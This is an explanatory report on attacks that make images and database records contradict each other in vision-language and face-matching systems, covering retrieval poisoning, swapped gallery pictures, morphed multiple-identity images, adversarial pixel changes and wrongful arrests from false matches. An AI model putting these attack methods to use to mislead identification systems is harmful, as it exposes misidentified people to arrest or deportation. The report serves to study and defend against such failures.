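# Cross-modal inconsistency attacks on models that match images to database records

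## How image-and-record systems work and where a contradiction can enter

A cross-modal inconsistency attack targets AI systems that answer questions from an image and a database record together. A "modality" is a kind of input, such as images, text or sound. The attacker makes the image and record contradict each other, for example by attaching the wrong name to a face, and the system gives a false answer without reporting the conflict. The same failure can happen by accident, when a clerk files a photo under the wrong name or a matching program confuses two people who look alike.

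An image-and-record system is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text (many papers call it a multimodal large language model). Training gives the model broad knowledge of the world but none of a particular office's staff or a particular user's dog, so developers connect it to a database. Much of the research concerns personal assistants that recognise a user's friends, pets and belongings. Companies have also explored recognising strangers' faces. MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Meta planned a feature that would let wearers of its smart glasses identify people and get information about them through its AI assistant. Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate* reports that WIRED found the system inactive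 in the glasses' companion app in June 2026, and that Meta removed most of it a day later.

### From photo to answer

For example, a camera at an office reception desk photographs a visitor, and the receptionist asks the system who the visitor is and what they do. The database holds one record for each staff member, with a name, job, short description and stored picture. The visitor is Ruth Adeyemi, who works in payroll.

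A neural network called an image encoder first turns the photo into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. Similar images get similar lists. The code in Meta's app used 2,048 numbers for each face, according to the digital-rights group EFF, which examined the app. Meta already uses embeddings elsewhere to catch scams that misuse public figures' photos and to confirm account holders' identities, according to its *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*.

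The software then compares the new embedding with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers. The visitor's photo gives (2, 1, 2), Adeyemi's stored picture gives (2, 2, 1), and the picture of Tom Hale, a network engineer, gives (1, −2, 2). The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares, which is 3 for all of them, so the product of any two lengths is 9. For Adeyemi, the products add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. For Hale, they add up to 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, and the score is 4/9, or about 0.44. The maximum score is 1, for lists that point in the same direction. Adeyemi's score is higher than Hale's, so the system selects Adeyemi's record.

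Some systems instead use Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the two points. Here it is 1.41 for Adeyemi and 3.16 for Hale. The two measures always rank the records in the same order when all lists have the same length, but they can disagree otherwise because cosine similarity ignores length. For example, a stored list of (4, 2, 4) would have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, with the visitor's photo, but it would be at distance 3, farther away than Adeyemi's list.

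If the software picks the record with the best score, it returns an employee's record even when the visitor is a courier who has none. The designer can set a minimum score to reduce such false matches, but raising it also makes the software miss more correct ones. In this report, the link is the resulting decision that a given record belongs to a given image.

Finally, the software fetches the linked record and puts it into the model's prompt with the photo and the question. Fetching records relevant to a question and giving them to a model to answer from is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model replies that this is Ruth Adeyemi from payroll. It can give this answer without recognising her, because her name is in the linked record.

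### A real design: RAP

*RAP* (Retrieval-Augmented Personalization), by Hao, Han and colleagues (2024), describes a design that later papers still use as a point of comparison. Each entry in a user's database holds a picture, a name and a brief description. The software finds an entry by its key, which is the picture's embedding, 768 numbers produced by CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. When a photo arrives, an object detector cuts out the people, pets or things in it. The software measures the Euclidean distance from each cut-out's embedding to every key, takes the two nearest pictures for each cut-out, and passes the closest two or three distinct entries to the model, with both picture and text. It doesn't pass on the distances, so the model has no figure to distinguish a close match from a poor one.

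A user can change the system's answers by editing the text. In one demonstration, the entry for a dog gave its favourite food as chicken, and the model answered "chicken". When the researchers changed the word to "beef", the model answered "beef". Hao and colleagues present this as a convenience because nobody has to retrain the model. It also means whoever can write to the database decides the answer, at least for questions that can't be answered from the photo.

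Their tests also show how much the output depends on the link between image and record. Retrieval got worse as the database grew, though with 500 entries the top five results still included more than 90% of the correct entries. Of the names in the larger RAP model's captions, 96.5% were correct, and this rose to 100% when the researchers skipped retrieval and supplied the right entries themselves. The model had also learned to discard irrelevant entries because its training data deliberately included some. Without those examples, the share of correct names fell to 58%.

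Later designs store more in each entry. *Training-Free Personalization via Retrieval and Reasoning on Fingerprints* (Das, Talon and colleagues, 2025) adds a category, a list of distinguishing attributes and an embedding of the written description. The system scores each entry by averaging the new photo's cosine similarities to the stored picture and to the description. This helps when appearance alone is misleading, but it also means that a false description can affect which record the system retrieves, as well as the answer the model gives from it.

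RAP's own model is weak by current standards. Kim, Lhim and Park (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave it four-choice questions about people and objects with pictures and records attached. It scored 33%, against 25% for guessing, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 83% with the records placed in the prompt. Across the models whose errors they analysed, the most common error was reasoning about the wrong person or object, which is a wrong link. RAP's retrieval step is less dated. Yu and Kweon (2026), in *ReCoG*, still describe stored CLIP embeddings with a nearest-neighbour search as a widely used method, and use CLIP similarity to draw up their own shortlist.

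### Image, record or link

An attacker or an accident can bring a contradiction into such a system at the image, the record or the link.

| What changes | Who or what could change it | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The person at the camera, through a disguise or a printed photo; anyone who uploads the image or controls the camera feed; by accident, an out-of-date photo | A misleading image with a true record |
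| Record | An employee with write access; an intruder; an outsider whose text the database collects from the web; by accident, a typing error or a missed update | A true image with a false record |
| Link | Anyone who can alter the keys or the matching software; by accident, a look-alike | A true image with a true record of someone else |

Changing a database may take little effort once someone has access to it, as in the case of Meta's dormant system. EFF reports that a researcher manually added a face to the app's database, and the glasses then detected that face when it came into view. The database was stored on the user's phone, so only the owner or someone else who had got hold of the phone would be able to do this.

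Changing a stored picture can cause the matching software to fetch the wrong record. Suppose someone replaces the picture in Adeyemi's record with one of Hale. When Hale walks in, the software works as designed and fetches the record with the nearest picture, which is now Adeyemi's. The model then receives Hale's photo, Hale's stored picture, and Adeyemi's name and job. Comparing the two pictures would reveal nothing wrong, because both show Hale.

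Some attacks create no contradiction between the image and the record. If an outsider holds a good print of Adeyemi's face up to the camera, the system receives an image that matches her record in every respect. Both describe Adeyemi rather than the person at the desk, so comparing them cannot reveal the deception.

The cause of a contradiction is seldom clear from the image and record alone. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) gives an example that doesn't involve faces. While helping a user shop on the web, GPT-4o recommended an item labelled as a Hawaiian shirt without mentioning that the picture showed an ordinary T-shirt. The seller may have written a false label, uploaded the wrong picture, or paired an accurate label with an accurate picture of a different product. The model would have received the same label and picture in each case.

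### What counts as a cross-modal inconsistency

A cross-modal inconsistency exists when a system presents an image and a text as being about the same thing and their contents cannot both be true. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, supply a formal version. They break the content of each source into single facts, F(image) and F(text), and define the conflict between the two as a set of pairs:

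C = {(v, t) : v in F(image), t in F(text), v and t cannot both be true in the given context}

One image and one record are enough to create a contradiction if they disagree and the database treats them as describing the same thing. A database can hold a photo of Adeyemi and a record of Hale without conflict, unless it links the two.

By this definition, many false records are consistent with the image. No photo of a dog contradicts "beef", and nothing in Adeyemi's face rules out her being head of security. But her photo would contradict a record that listed a grey beard.

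A wrong name is harder to detect because a face does not show a person's name. If the photo shows Adeyemi and the linked record presents her as Hale, they contradict each other, and the case meets the definition. But detecting the conflict requires more than that photo and name, such as a stored picture of Hale, a description of him, or prior familiarity with one of the faces. RAP gives the model the stored picture along with the text. A system that passes on only the text removes one of the few ways to check the name.

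An input can also contain a contradiction, even a discoverable one, that plays no part in the model's reasoning. Tang and colleagues call a conflict in the input "objective" and one that the model draws on while reasoning "effective". Between 82% and 90% of their image–text examples produced an effective conflict, depending on which of three models they ran. They built the examples to provoke conflicts, so these rates don't show how often effective conflicts occur in ordinary use.

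### Neighbouring problems

A conflict with stored knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training, is a different kind of conflict. If Adeyemi's record places her office in "Sydney, the capital of Australia", the text conflicts with what the model has learned, whatever the photo shows. Tang and colleagues classify conflicts between text and stored knowledge, and between images and stored knowledge, separately from conflicts between images and text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) also treats mismatches between pictures and their descriptions as a separate line of research. The types can overlap. If the visitor is a famous actor and the record gives the name Hale, the model may need its stored knowledge of the actor's face to notice the mismatch.

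Invisible pixel changes act on the encoder. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes how attackers add a disturbance to an image and keep it below a set size, so that a person sees no difference but the model describes something that is not there. A photo of Adeyemi altered this way still looks like Adeyemi to a person and still agrees with her record. If the disturbance shifts the embedding far enough that the software fetches Hale's record instead, the pixel change has caused a cross-modal inconsistency.

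The same survey treats instructions hidden in images as a separate family of attacks because they are meant to change whose orders the model follows. A database record can contradict a badge that reads "Head of Security", but it can't contradict a card that orders the reader to let the bearer in, because an order is neither true nor false. The survey also uses "poisoning" to mean tampering with training data. Poisoning a database instead means adding or altering stored records so that the system later gives a wrong answer, without changing the trained model.

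"Cross-modal inconsistency" can also refer to a model's answers rather than its inputs. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) call a model cross-modally inconsistent when it answers differently depending on whether the same content is presented as text or as an image.

### An old photo and a vague record

Suppose Adeyemi's stored picture is ten years old and shows long dark hair, while the text, which a colleague updated last month, describes short grey hair. Each is accurate for its own date. If the record dates the picture, both can be true. If the record presents both as her current appearance, they contradict each other because the picture was not updated. An attacker could create the same contradiction by submitting an old photo as a new one. This counts as changing the image in the table's sense, even though the pixels stay the same.

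Das and colleagues point out that earlier personalisation methods assumed that personal objects do not change over time. Strong models now handle such changes fairly well when they have a picture to compare. In a task from Kim and colleagues that asks what has changed in someone's appearance since the stored picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and RAP 48%. Another of their tasks asks models to use the history in the record to work out when a photo was taken. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96% and RAP 10%, well below chance. So a model may still be able to infer a missing date if the record contains enough history.

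A vague record does not create an inconsistency. Hale's might describe "a man of about forty with dark hair", which fits half the engineering floor, but it is true of Hale, so a photo of Hale cannot contradict it. Yu and Kweon found that models that describe each entry on its own typically produce descriptions like this, such as "a dark bird with a streaked breast", which is true of many species and does not help tell them apart.

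The harm comes when the software links a photo to the wrong record. If it attaches Hale's record to a photo of his colleague Ben Osei, the name doesn't match the person, but the model has no basis for detecting the mistake because the record's description fits Osei just as well. Yu and Kweon's method stores a text for each pair of entries describing how the two differ, which means 190 texts for twenty people. If one of those texts noted that Hale, unlike Osei, has a scar through his left eyebrow, the same mistake would produce a contradiction that the model could detect from the photo.

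## Matching a face to a named record

A false link gives the model a true record of the wrong person. At the reception desk, this could happen only if the software confused two faces among a few dozen. Police forces and immigration agencies compare a new face with a gallery of thousands or millions of stored, named face images, and a false link becomes more likely as the gallery grows. Most of these agencies use dedicated face matchers rather than vision-language models, but the matcher, like the retrieval step at the desk, determines whose record comes back.

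### Verification, search and the threshold

In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity and the software checks it. If Adeyemi taps her staff card at a door and looks into a camera, the software compares her face with the one picture stored under her name. In one-to-many search, which the reception desk uses, nobody has claimed an identity, so the software looks through the whole gallery for a match.

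In both cases the software accepts a match when the similarity score reaches a threshold. It can wrongly accept two different people as the same person, or fail to recognise one person in two photos. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs a leading public test of face matchers, measures both errors separately for verification and search. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the four rates as follows.

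| | Wrong person accepted | Right person missed |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | False match rate: share of comparisons between two different people that reach the threshold | False non-match rate: share of comparisons between two photos of one person that fall below it |
| Search | False alarm rate: share of searches for people absent from the gallery that return anyone at all | Miss rate: share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them |

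Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and the right balance depends on the use. At an aircraft gate, a miss sends a passenger to the desk with a paper boarding pass, while a false alarm might let a stowaway on board. An airline would therefore set the threshold high.

Police investigators have often searched without any threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, say eight, in order of similarity, and a person reviews them. If the suspect isn't in the gallery, all eight are the wrong person. The false alarm rate for these searches is therefore 100% by design, and the method relies entirely on investigators to rule out the wrong candidates.

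Similarity scores are also easy to misread. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and NIST warns against treating any of these scores as the probability of a match. An "85% match" does not mean an 85% chance that two photos show the same person.

### How the risk grows with the gallery

Suppose a visitor is not in the gallery. Call the false match rate f and the number of gallery pictures N. A single comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another, all N of them avoid a false match with probability (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false match is whatever remains:

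P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − f)^N

With a false match rate of one in a million and a gallery of twenty staff, the chance that a search produces at least one false match is about one in 50,000. With the same matcher and a gallery of one million, the chance is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. The expected number of false matches per search is the gallery size times the false match rate, which is 1 for the larger gallery. About 37% of searches of that gallery would produce no false matches, another 37% would produce one, and 26% would produce two or more.

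Some real galleries are far larger. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* describes Mobile Fortify, a phone app that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to identify people from their faces. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 200 million images would produce 200 false matches on average, though several could show the same person. Keeping the chance of any false match to 1% would require a false match rate of about one in 20 billion.

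If the person is in the gallery, their own picture will normally score higher than the false matches, so a system that returns only the best candidate will usually return the right person. If they are not in the gallery, anyone the system returns is the wrong person.

There are two reasons to doubt the independence assumption behind the formula. The first is that some search programs adjust each score according to the other scores in the gallery, or index the pictures so that they never make all N comparisons. NIST cautions that the formula is wrong for such programs, and notes that some of them keep the false alarm rate roughly flat as the gallery grows.

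Some people resemble many others, so their false matches come in clusters. If every visitor had a false match rate of one in a million, searching a gallery of a million would produce one false match on average, and about 63% of searches would produce at least one. If one visitor in ten had a rate of ten in a million and the rest had a rate of zero, the average would be the same, but only about 10% of searches would produce any false matches, and those would average ten each. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) describes an extreme case, in which nine images made to attack the FaceNet matcher between them matched 57% to 58.5% of the people in a test database.

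False match rates also differ between groups of people. In one NIST test of a commercial algorithm with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000, the measured rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The photos were well-lit frontal portraits, so poor photography doesn't explain the difference. NIST attributes it to training data that lacks diversity and to training that isn't designed to equalise the rates.

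NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) explains that a group's share of the gallery also matters. In its toy example, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between the sexes. For people who are not in the gallery, the chance of a false match is 18% for a woman and 0.8% for a man, even though the gallery holds four times as many men.

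### How good the leading matchers are

Leading matchers make few errors under test conditions, and they're still improving. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in NIST's largest search test, which used a gallery of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors in another NIST test, on visa and border photos, by more than 40% since its 2025 submission.

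ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* covers results from August 2025, in which the American company ROC's algorithm searched a gallery of 1.6 million faces and failed to rank the right person first in just under "0.001 percent" of searches. That figure may be a mistake for a proportion of 0.001, which would be 0.1%.

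A false alarm rate of one in a thousand is hard to achieve with a large gallery. By the formula, a matcher searching 12 million people would need a false match rate of about one in 12 billion. The false match rate of one in a million used above is a common reference point for verification. Patrick Grother of NIST uses it to chart the progress of ROC's algorithms from 2017 to 2026, and lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. An agency still using a matcher it bought years ago may have much higher error rates than the current rankings suggest.

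Other NIST figures allow a rough estimate of false matches in a gallery as large as ICE's. When comparing demographic groups, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the false alarm rate among East European women is 0.2%, which implies a false match rate of about one in 16 million for that group. If this rate applied to every comparison in a gallery of 200 million images, a search for someone who isn't in it would still produce about 12 false matches. Agencies can raise the threshold further, but searches will then miss more people who are in the gallery.

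### One trial, three error rates

Police in Western Australia trialled live face recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Cameras on or near marked police vehicles scanned passers-by and compared them with a list of people the police were looking for. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports 905,117 faces scanned, 209 alerts and 8 incorrect alerts after three months. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives final figures of 1,380,882 scans, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts.

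The police put the error rate at 0.00065%, which is 9 divided by the number of faces scanned. Other denominators give very different rates. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* put the watchlist at around 4,000 people early in the trial. If the watchlist stayed that size and the software compared every face with every entry, it made about 4,000 comparisons per scan.

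| Wrong alerts as a share of | First three months (8 wrong) | Whole trial (9 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1 in 450 million | 1 in 610 million |
| Faces scanned | 1 in 113,000 (0.0009%) | 1 in 153,000 (0.00065%) |
| Alerts | 1 in 26 (3.8%) | 1 in 32 (3.1%) |

Different people need different rates. A developer who wants to know how well the matcher tells two faces apart needs the rate per comparison. A passer-by who wants to know how likely the system is to flag them by mistake needs the rate per scan. An officer who has just received an alert should use the rate per alert, which is nearly 5,000 times the published rate.

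Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls the 0.00065% a "false match rate", which NIST defines as the rate per comparison. The mistake matters if someone uses the number to plan a larger system. With 0.00065% as f and a list of 4,000 people, the formula predicts a false alarm for about 2.6% of passers-by, which is thousands of times the trial's actual rate.

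The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose the cameras had scanned the same crowd and made the same 9 errors, but only a tenth as many wanted people had been there. The system would have raised about 28 correct alerts, and nearly a quarter of all alerts would have been wrong, even though the matcher was the same.

None of the rates covers misses, because the scans do not show how many people on the list walked past undetected. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argued that the police should also count how many of the trial's 122 arrests end in convictions, according to UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*, which cites The Guardian. But a conviction rate would not measure how accurately the system matches faces, because a correct match does not establish that the person committed an offence, and someone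 correctly identified can later be acquitted.

Under police policy, an alert alone is not grounds for arrest. Officers compare the images and talk to the person before acting. UA.News reports that the police commissioner, Col Blanch, said officers spoke to everyone the system wrongly flagged and arrested none of them. Officers could ask for a name and check it because the person was in front of them.

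### When a match contradicted other evidence

The wrong alerts in Western Australia and the cases that follow were errors, with no sign that anyone tampered with a photo, a record or the software. They are relevant to attacks because people had a face match and other evidence that conflicted with it, and in several cases they acted on the match.

Besides suggesting a name, Mobile Fortify returns a date of birth, a nationality, identification numbers and whether an immigration judge has decided that the person should be deported, according to 404 Media. A wrong match can therefore attach another person's details, including any deportation decision, to the person in front of the camera.

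During an immigration raid in Oregon, officers used the app on a detained woman, and it returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reported this, citing testimony from an official at Customs and Border Protection, ICE's sister agency. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1353* (2026) dates the raid to about October 2025 and the first report to 19 January 2026.

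One woman could not be both people, so the officers could have known that at least one result was false without seeing any document. A single scan would have given them a wrong name without that warning. ICE says that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. Always preferring the app removes one of the few independent checks on a wrong match. A birth certificate can reasonably be doubted, since it normally has no photo and one person can carry another's, but a certificate in a different name should at least prompt an officer to investigate.

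The other cases began with a photo of an unknown suspect. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car in a grocery store parking lot and later learned it was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and that time cards showed him at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. Police still arrested him, and he spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

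The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that face recognition is one tool among many and that it is wrong to assume it was the deciding factor. The only other investigative step Reason identifies is a photo lineup, which investigators showed to the witness and his brother.

The same office ran the search in an earlier case. In 2023, police in nearby Jacksonville Beach arrested a man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that the face match was the key evidence police used against his alibi, and that he was later cleared. In June 2026 he joined an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawsuit against the Jacksonville Beach police and others, which alleges that officers let the software "stand in for an investigation".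 Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, had said of the case in 2025 that he would turn away any officer who sought an arrest on a face match alone, and that they would need "a lot more".

A third case is at an earlier stage. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (McConvey, 2026) describes a suit over the arrest of a woman named Lipps, who spent six months in jail. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated a face recognition result as sufficient grounds for arrest, without corroborating evidence. No court has yet tested this allegation.

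The ACLU has identified at least 15 people whom US police have arrested since 2019 because of false face matches, including Richardson and Dillon. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches the police ran and how many mistaken arrests never became public.

A photo lineup that follows a software match largely repeats the same test. The software chose the candidate because he resembles the person in the footage. Investigators then place his photo among "fillers", photos of other people who look like him. As the ACLU argues in Dillon's lawsuit, the candidate is likely to be the person in the array who looks most like the real offender, so a witness may pick him for the same reason that the software did. A larger gallery makes this worse, because a search of more faces is likely to turn up a closer look-alike. Another comparison of similar pictures cannot settle whether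 the match is correct, but an address or a time card might, because neither depends on what the person looks like.

Detroit adopted a rule along these lines in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested in 2020. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, explains that without independent evidence, detectives there may not base a lineup on a face match or seek an arrest warrant based on a match and the lineup that followed it. The article proposes a general test, which is to remove the name that the software suggested from the case file and see what evidence still connects the person to the offence. According to published accounts, very little would have remained against Richardson.

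### The face of A under the name of B

An attacker who can change the gallery can cause a misidentification even when the matcher works correctly. In a corrupted pair, the gallery stores A's face under B's name, as when Hale's picture replaced the one in Adeyemi's record. The software then matches A's face correctly and returns B's name. The error rates above do not cover this case, and a more accurate matcher would make the attack more reliable because it would recognise A more often.

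A simple swap is hard to get past a careful clerk because A and B generally look different. Some offices also require a trusted person to confirm that the picture is a good likeness. Andrews, Tanay and Griffin (2019), in *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification*, studied a subtler version that uses a multiple-identity image, a single picture that resembles two people. An accomplice, B, has the picture stored under B's own name. It passes inspection because it looks like B, but it also looks like A, so A can then pass as B.

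This can work because of the angles between embeddings. A cosine similarity of 1 means two embeddings are 0° apart, and a similarity of 0 means they are 90° apart. In the matchers that Andrews and colleagues tested, pictures of two different people were typically about 90° apart, and pictures of the same person about 40° to 60° apart. The match threshold has to be fairly loose to accept that much variation in one person's pictures. If A's embedding is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1), a point halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), is 45° from each. That is as close as many genuine pictures of either person, so the matcher accepts it as both.

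The researchers first calculated that a perfect halfway image would succeed about 95% of the time with controlled frontal portraits. With varied photos from the web, the rate was about 40%, because a new photo of A might differ greatly from the one used to calculate the halfway point.

The researchers then tested real images. They took two portraits of each of 993 people, using one to prepare the attack and the other to represent the face at the camera. They formed 10,000 random pairs of people and counted an attack as successful only if the matcher accepted the same image as both members of the pair. They focused on the threshold with a false match rate of 0.1%, which guidelines from the EU border agency Frontex recommend for automated border control, according to the paper. The attack images were of three kinds: real photos of a third person who resembled both, chosen from 2.8 million;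 morphs, which blend the two portraits; and faces that a neural network generated to lie near the halfway point.

| Matcher attacked | Real third person | Morph | Generated face |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet-128 | 8.6% | 37.2% | 76.9% |
| SENet-256 | 3.8% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| LightCNN | 1.4% | 66.4% | 54.2% |

The researchers used SENet-128 to choose the real photos and generate the artificial faces, so the other two rows show how well these attacks carry over to a matcher the attacker cannot access. Generated faces still succeeded more than half the time against LightCNN, which has a different design and different training data, so keeping a matcher secret is not enough to protect it. Real look-alikes were much less effective, and Andrews and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about a billion photos to reach a 50% success rate. Morphs did best against LightCNN, even though the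 three matchers had similar accuracy on ordinary photos, so an accuracy ranking is a poor guide to which matcher resists morphs best.

A stricter threshold stops most of these attacks but also rejects more genuine pairs. With the false match rate lowered to 0.001%, generated faces succeeded against SENet-128 only 10.6% of the time. In a separate test on varied web photos, that threshold cut the share of genuine pairs that the matcher recognised from 83% to 53%.

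The success rates come from small images and research matchers that are now several years old, so they don't show how often the attack would work at a border today. The geometric argument is less dated. Training a matcher to push different people further apart does not help, because an image halfway between two people at 90° is still 45° from both. A matcher that placed all pictures of one person much closer together would help, because its threshold could then be well under 45°. The gains NIST has measured since 2019 suggest progress in that direction, but its ordinary search tests do not include images made to match two people.

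Another defence is software that detects manipulated pictures, either by examining the submitted picture for signs of manipulation or by comparing it with a picture of the same person from a trusted source. Andrews and colleagues judged that every detector they reviewed did poorly on images unlike those it had trained on. The images in their own study had visible flaws, such as ghostly double outlines, and they doubted that a human expert would mistake one for either person. But they expected attackers to remove such flaws. They predicted that a detector trained on the images of 2019 might work until 2020 and would probably fail in 2021. They had more hope for software that learns the normal range of face photos and flags anything outside it. According to Grother, NIST now has a separate test track for morph detection.

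Comparing the picture with the rest of the record is unlikely to expose a good morph, because the picture was made to fit B's description as well as B's face. An office can make the attack harder by taking the photo itself, so the accomplice cannot submit a prepared one. That would not stop an employee or intruder who can replace the picture later.

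## How general-purpose models attach names to faces

A dedicated face matcher gets a name only from the database record it selects. A general-purpose vision-language model may recognise a famous face from its training, read a name on a caption or badge, or take the name from a record that another program supplies. Some developers train their models to refuse to recognise or compare faces, which also limits the models' ability to notice a wrong name.

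### Famous faces

CLIP, the encoder in RAP, gives a photo and its caption similar embeddings. A photo of an actor should therefore be close to text containing the actor's name. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) tested how many names such models had learned.

The researchers used up to 30 photos of a person and a list of 1,000 names that included the right one. They put each name into a phrase such as "a photo of NAME" and matched each photo to the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. The model's answer was the name matched to the most photos. For example, the answer was correct if 12 photos matched the right name, 10 matched another name and the other 8 were spread among the remaining names. The researchers repeated this with 21 phrasings and counted a person as recognised if at least one phrasing gave the right name.

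The first tests used models trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. The method recognised more than 69% of the 144 people whose names appeared in the captions, though each name appeared fewer than 300 times. It did not falsely recognise any of the 8 people whose names did not appear, but 8 is too few to show how rare such errors are.

For a more controlled test, the researchers trained their own models on 2.8 million images, adding captioned photos of 100 people and leaving out another 100. With 75 photos of each person, the models recognised over 95% of the people they had seen and fewer than 1.8% of the others. With only one photo of each person, one of the models still recognised 24.9%.

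Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that lucky hits are very unlikely, because the chance of picking the right name is one in 1,000 for each photo and these chances multiply. Multiplying them assumes that the photos are independent. If a model always matched a person's face with the same name, right or wrong, 30 photos would be no better than one, and 21 phrasings would give up to a 2.1% chance of a lucky hit. The false recognition rates they measured on their own models are compatible with this higher estimate.

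The CLIP test gave the model a list to choose from. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked InternVL3.5-14B, an open model, to name 21 famous men without a list, using four images of each. It correctly named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four images, Cristiano Ronaldo in one and the other 18 men in none. Of the 84 answers, 9 were right, 10 were some form of "I don't know" and 65 were wrong names. The model twice identified Lionel Messi as Ronaldo. The prompt asked for only a name, which may have encouraged guessing. A model like this could raise a false alarm over a correct record because it associates the face with the wrong name.

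*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,000 four-choice questions about faces. None scored above 60% overall, but two large open models scored 69% on naming celebrities, compared with 33% for human participants and 29% for random choice.

GPT-4o scored only 28% on the same celebrity questions but 78% on matching high-resolution faces, so poor visual perception probably doesn't explain the low score. The benchmark counts refusals as wrong answers, and Narayan and colleagues found that GPT-4o often declined questions about age, gender and race because of its safety training. It probably declined many of the celebrity questions too. A score near chance can therefore mean either that a model doesn't recognise the faces or that it refuses to answer.

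### Comparing two pictures

Stored knowledge doesn't help a model identify Adeyemi because she is not famous. To check her name against her face, a model would have to compare the camera's photo with her stored picture. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) measured this ability in 27 open models. The study left out commercial models because the photo collections' licences did not allow the photos to be used with them.

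Researchers showed each model two photos and asked it to answer yes or no to whether they were of the same person. Each of six test sets had 6,000 pairs, half of them matching, so guessing would score 50%. The best general-purpose model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1%, while a dedicated matcher averaged 97.3%. Nine of the general-purpose models averaged within one point of 50%. One of these, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, scored exactly 50.00% on every set. A model that always gave the same answer would get that score, and if the answer was always "yes", it would also approve every wrong name.

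Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell to 66% on pairs of photos taken about 30 years apart, while the dedicated matcher scored 98%. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy also varied by group, from 60% on African faces to 77% on white faces. The dedicated matcher scored between 97% and 100% on every group. Larger models were not reliably better, as the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged 70% and the 7-billion version 77%.

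An accuracy of 81% is too low for routine checking. Suppose the software at a reception desk links 1,000 visitors to records and gets 10 of them wrong. If Qwen2-VL-7B makes mistakes equally often on matching and non-matching pairs, it will catch about 8 of the wrong links but reject about 187 of the 990 correct ones, compared with about 27 for the dedicated matcher. A receptionist would soon ignore Qwen2-VL-7B's warnings. Newer models are probably better, given Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score on Kim and colleagues' questions about changes in appearance. But those questions are based on the premise that the person is the same, so they don't measure how well a model notices a different person.

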